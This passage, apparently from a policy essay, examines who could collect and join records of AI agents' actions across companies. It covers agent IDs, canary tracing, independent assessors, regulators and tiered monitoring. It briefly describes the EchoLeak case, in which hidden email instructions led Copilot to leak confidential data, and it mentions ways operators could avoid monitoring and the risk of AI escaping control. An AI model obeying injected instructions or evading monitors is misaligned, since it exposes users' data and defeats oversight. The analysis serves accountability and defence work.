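In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) propose systems outside the agent, which they compare to traffic lights rather than driver training. One is an agent ID that links sub-agents to the agent that created them, even across services, which an ordinary access token can't do because it works for only one service. Another is a trusted intermediary that knows which person or company is behind an agent and reveals their identity only when necessary, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

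Another proposal is to let anyone who deals with an agent, including other agents, report incidents. If one agent sends another a harmful prompt, the first agent's deployer may never learn what the prompt did. Reports could also cover agents that people run on their own computers, where no intermediary can monitor them. But attackers could flood the system with false reports, so someone would have to filter them out.

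### What an investigator would ask for

*Visibility into AI Agents* treats logs mainly as a record of an agent's behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* argues that investigators also need to know how the system was built and what state its tools were in. In the sales case, the evidence would come from several companies:

| Information | What it could explain | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| The employee's request and the model's prompts | Whether anyone asked for pay figures | Operator, and the cloud if it kept them |
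| Logs from the program around the model | Whether shared memory mixed up two jobs | Operator or the agent's maker |
| The model's change log | Whether an update had changed its behaviour | Model provider |
| The file tool's permissions, state and errors | Why the agent could open the pay table | File server's owner |
| The layout agent's prompts and tool calls | What it did with the figures | Layout company |

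A perfect trace would therefore still leave out the model's change log, which belongs to a company that took no part in the task.

The paper uses EchoLeak as an example of the problem. This flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. Public advisories described the attack, but outsiders couldn't determine whether the model had mistaken the instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't and followed them anyway. They would have needed the prompts, the model's reasoning and details of Microsoft's defences.

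Public incident databases can't fill this gap, because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. Developers have much better records, but only of their own systems, and they have little incentive to share findings that make them look bad. Governments can require reports and compare them across companies, though *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* warns that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse them. When the paper came out in 2025, no secure system existed for sharing detailed incident data between organisations.

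### What companies have built since

Companies have made more progress on identifying agents than on responding to harm. Signed web requests and tokens that name both user and agent put parts of the 2024 and 2025 proposals into practice, although few agents sign their requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise judges that the infrastructure for detecting and remedying harmful behaviour by agents is less mature.

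Chan and colleagues anticipated one reason for uneven progress. A company benefits from monitoring its own agent even if nobody else does the same, but an agent ID is useful only if other companies recognise it.

### The operator, or a checkpoint on the path

The operator is the easiest collector to appoint. The Singapore Consensus gives this job to whoever hands out the work, and the manufacturer already has contracts with its suppliers. But after a leak, the operator would hold evidence that might be used against it. An outside witness can expose later deletions, but can't make the operator record an embarrassing event.

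Chan and colleagues suggest that courts and regulators count good records in an operator's favour when deciding what the operator owes. This could help with the concern in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that companies unsure of their liability may prefer not to document incidents.

A gateway like Mishra and Sharad's could collect the same calls without relying on the agent to report them. Chan and colleagues propose a different role for cloud companies, which can notice unusually large deployments from the computing they use. If these turn out to be agents, the cloud company could ask the customer to prove that it has identifiers and logs. The company would check that the records exist without reading them. One office agent would probably be too small for the company to notice.

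### Model providers that warn each other

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in March 2025 that its members had agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. This could help when an attacker spreads requests across several providers so that no single provider sees the whole pattern. It wouldn't produce a joined trajectory, because model providers don't receive the tool servers' logs.

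Chocron and colleagues propose a way for someone affected by an agent to use the providers' records. It relies on a *canary*, a distinctive piece of text planted where the agent will read it:

1. A website that notices a suspicious agent puts the canary in a page it serves.
2. The agent's software includes the page in its next prompt, so the canary reaches the company running the model.
3. An investigating authority gives that company the canary.
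4. The company searches its records for the canary and finds the session and the customer's account.

In tests on real agents, simple canaries worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to hide. Chocron and colleagues use canaries based on the meaning of the text for operators who filter or reword what their agents read. These canaries are hard to remove without making the agent worse at its task.

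The method doesn't require every agent to register in advance. But the website has to notice the agent during the visit, which Services Australia apparently didn't do when OpenAI's agent entered its Medicare portal. The authority also has to find the right company to ask, though one provider could help by passing the canary to the others. No provider could search for an agent running a downloaded model on its owner's machine.

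### An independent assessor inside the developer

In October 2026, METR proposed telling the public more about the risk that developers could lose control of their most advanced AI systems. The relevant records are therefore mainly the developers' own.

Recent agreements indicate how much access an assessor might get. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces a further step: a METR team has started to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help attackers. Assessors can instead study the material and publish their conclusions.

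Earlier review terms were much tighter. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication, though it did neither. The three expect different terms in future.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms give them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

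An assessor with employee-like access can obtain only what the company's employees can. A METR team at Anthropic wouldn't find the manufacturer's prompts if the manufacturer bought Claude through Bedrock. In the Hugging Face case, an assessor inside OpenAI could have read the agents' transcripts but would have needed Hugging Face's platform logs and the log from the outside sandbox as well. METR's pilot covered four developers, but it examined the agents each one used internally, not a task that passed between them.

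The independence of evaluators is also disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed the ties, and has said that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

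The objection about revocable access is the most serious, because replacing METR with another assessor wouldn't solve it, though a law or a long-term contract could. As a warning, Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often failed to check them. One study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than others.

Ajeya Cotra was one of the three researchers who studied OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of auditing is premature because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An assessor can check whether a log exists, but the assessor's judgement about future risk is much harder for anyone else to verify. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public where possible.

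### A regulator with access on demand

A regulator could obtain records that competitors would not give each other. Chan and colleagues cite the US regulator for futures trading, which collects identifying information about traders above a certain size to combine their activity across accounts and brokers. A similar rule for agents could apply only to large or risky deployments, which would probably exclude the sales report.

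*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) recommends that governments support standards for agent identifiers and work with developers early to understand how agents behave. The identifiers would show which developer is accountable and give outside researchers something to analyse. Governments would do less than if they held everyone's logs, and the identifiers would make the logs easier to join when a regulator demands them.

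The table compares the five candidates.

| Observer | Coverage | Incentives | Power to intervene | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its own agent's calls, and whatever suppliers send | Wants to fix faults, but not to prove its own liability | Can stop its agent at any step | Controls evidence against itself |
| Gateway or cloud | Traffic that passes through it | Customers may pay for monitoring, but also want privacy | Can block the next call | Misses traffic that takes another route |
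| Model providers together | Model calls that members handle | All gain from catching misuse, but each reveals its problems to rivals | Can suspend accounts | Miss tool servers' work and privately run models |
| Independent assessor | What the host company lets it examine | Wants a good reputation, but also continued access | Usually none beyond publishing | The host can withdraw access |
| Regulator | Companies it has legal power over | Has a public duty, but limited staff | Can issue orders and fines, usually afterwards | Slow, and may lack expertise |

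### Google DeepMind's proposals for chains and markets of agents

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose that delegation should transfer responsibility and accountability along with the task. In a chain of agents, each party could monitor the next and pass a signed report back. For example, if the layout company used a subcontractor, it would send the manufacturer a report on that subcontractor.

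This avoids a central store and fits existing contracts. But the manufacturer would depend on the layout company to report honestly on a supplier it had chosen, and one missing report could hide everything further down the chain.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, argues that very general abilities could first emerge from groups of agents, none of which has those abilities alone. It proposes controlled markets in which agents deal with each other under common rules, with audits, reputations and oversight. Whoever ran such a market could notice patterns across companies and suspend a participant. The market's records wouldn't cover an agent's internal work or deals it made outside the market.

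### Light checks on everything, costly checks on a few

Whoever reads the record will need a way to choose what to examine closely. In the Tech Policy Press article *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) give the example of a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. For the bank, logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and the data would still be spread across companies that don't share it.

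One proposal is *tiered monitoring*. A bank would monitor an agent that checks loan applications more heavily than one that summarises meetings. Within each deployment, a check that uses little compute could cover all traffic and send only suspicious cases for more intensive analysis. Anthropic used this method to reduce the computing overhead of one of its safety systems from 23% to about 1%.

Such a large saving is possible because the expensive analysis runs only on requests that a light check flags. Suppose the analysis adds 23% to the cost of each request it covers, while the light check adds 0.5% to every request and flags 2% of them. If the flagged requests are of average cost, the total overhead is 0.5% + (2% × 23%), or 0.96%. The 0.5% and 2% figures are invented, and Anthropic's own may differ.

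The saving depends on the light check flagging the right cases. In the sales case, reading a file and posting a document are both routine. To flag this case, a check would need data showing that the file was confidential and that the document was going outside the company. Only the operator or its gateway is likely to have both facts.

Srikumar and Nguyen also point to the way network engineers log a sample of traffic, such as one packet in 1,000. Random sampling works well for measuring traffic, but it would leave an investigator with disconnected pieces of an agent's trajectory. In high-risk deployments, it would be better to keep basic records of every call and limit the analysis instead.

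People still have to review what the software flags. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in corporate security centres experience burnout, and many of the alerts they handle are false. In the bank example, a reviewer would also need to know enough about lending to tell a defensible decision from discrimination.

Srikumar and Nguyen call for a shared trace format that records which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. They want it to include rules on who can read the records and how long companies keep them. OpenTelemetry already covers the model and the tools, but it makes recording the data optional and leaves access and retention to each company, so those parts of the proposal would add the most.

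Some people would rather limit what agents can do than monitor them. Srikumar and Nguyen agree that such limits are useful but say the limits work only against failures someone has predicted. Google DeepMind's June 2026 roadmap for monitoring its own internal agents warns that containing and overseeing them will require "increasingly costly measures". Monitoring agents across several companies will probably be harder still.

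### Objections to a joined record

The most serious objection is surveillance. Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of people's work, information about agents may amount to information about their users. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring all their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. The paper proposes limiting how many records each reader can obtain and how detailed they are. A researcher might get totals, while an investigator could request one person's records by showing a compelling need, perhaps to an independent adjudicator. These limits would help, but a government could later relax them.

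Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The layout company could let an assessor read its agent's prompts on its own premises and report only whether the pay figures had gone anywhere else. The manufacturer would get its answer without learning how the agent works, provided both companies trusted the assessor.

Competition law limits what rivals can share. A list of suspicious accounts could reveal a provider's customers and how much they buy, and an agreement to refuse service to someone could count as a boycott. US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats was unlikely to cause legal problems. By the same reasoning, providers could share a canary or an attacker's server address and each decide separately how to respond. They should leave out prices, sales volumes and ordinary customers' names.

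A central store of trajectories would be a target for thieves. Chan and colleagues note that leaked agent records could reveal which users are worth attacking and which websites their agents visit, so an attacker could plant hidden instructions there. Keeping records with each company reduces this risk, but each company still has to protect its own.

Some operators will avoid monitoring altogether by running a downloaded model, splitting a task between providers or having their agent use websites as a person would. Tool servers could refuse agents without recognised identifiers, but Chan and colleagues worry that this would push everyone towards a few approved companies. They suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services and developing free tools to issue them. This would give honest operators less reason to avoid the system, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker from doing so.

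### Local logs that others can query

The objections are weaker if companies keep their own logs and answer narrow requests. In the sales case, the process might work like this:

1. On the morning of the telephone call, the manufacturer sends every supplier the trace identifier and asks it to preserve the matching records.
2. The suppliers return metadata: times, tool names and the links between calls.
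3. The manufacturer joins the metadata and finds two file reads shortly before the hand-off to the layout company.
4. It asks the file server's owner for the names of those two files and nothing else.
5. If the layout company won't say what it did with the figures, the manufacturer asks an agreed assessor or a court to decide.

Metadata alone wouldn't explain the leak, but it would show which contents to request. Metadata can still do harm, because a trace can reveal who a company's suppliers are and when it uses them. Suppliers could also return incomplete answers, though signed receipts would expose some of the omissions.

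The preservation request matters because companies delete their records at different times. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping full logs for a default period and extending it if an investigation begins. It also suggests longer periods for agents doing risky work, such as helping with financial decisions.

An affected third party can't start at step 1 if it doesn't know who ran the agent. Some courts can help. Under the 1973 *Norwich Pharmacal* ruling, an English court can order a company innocently involved in someone else's wrongdoing to identify the wrongdoer. A third party with a signed request that led to the agent's maker could ask for such an order to find the operator. The maker would need to have kept a record of which customer sent the request. Getting the order could easily take longer than 30 days, so the third party should immediately ask the maker to preserve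 that record.
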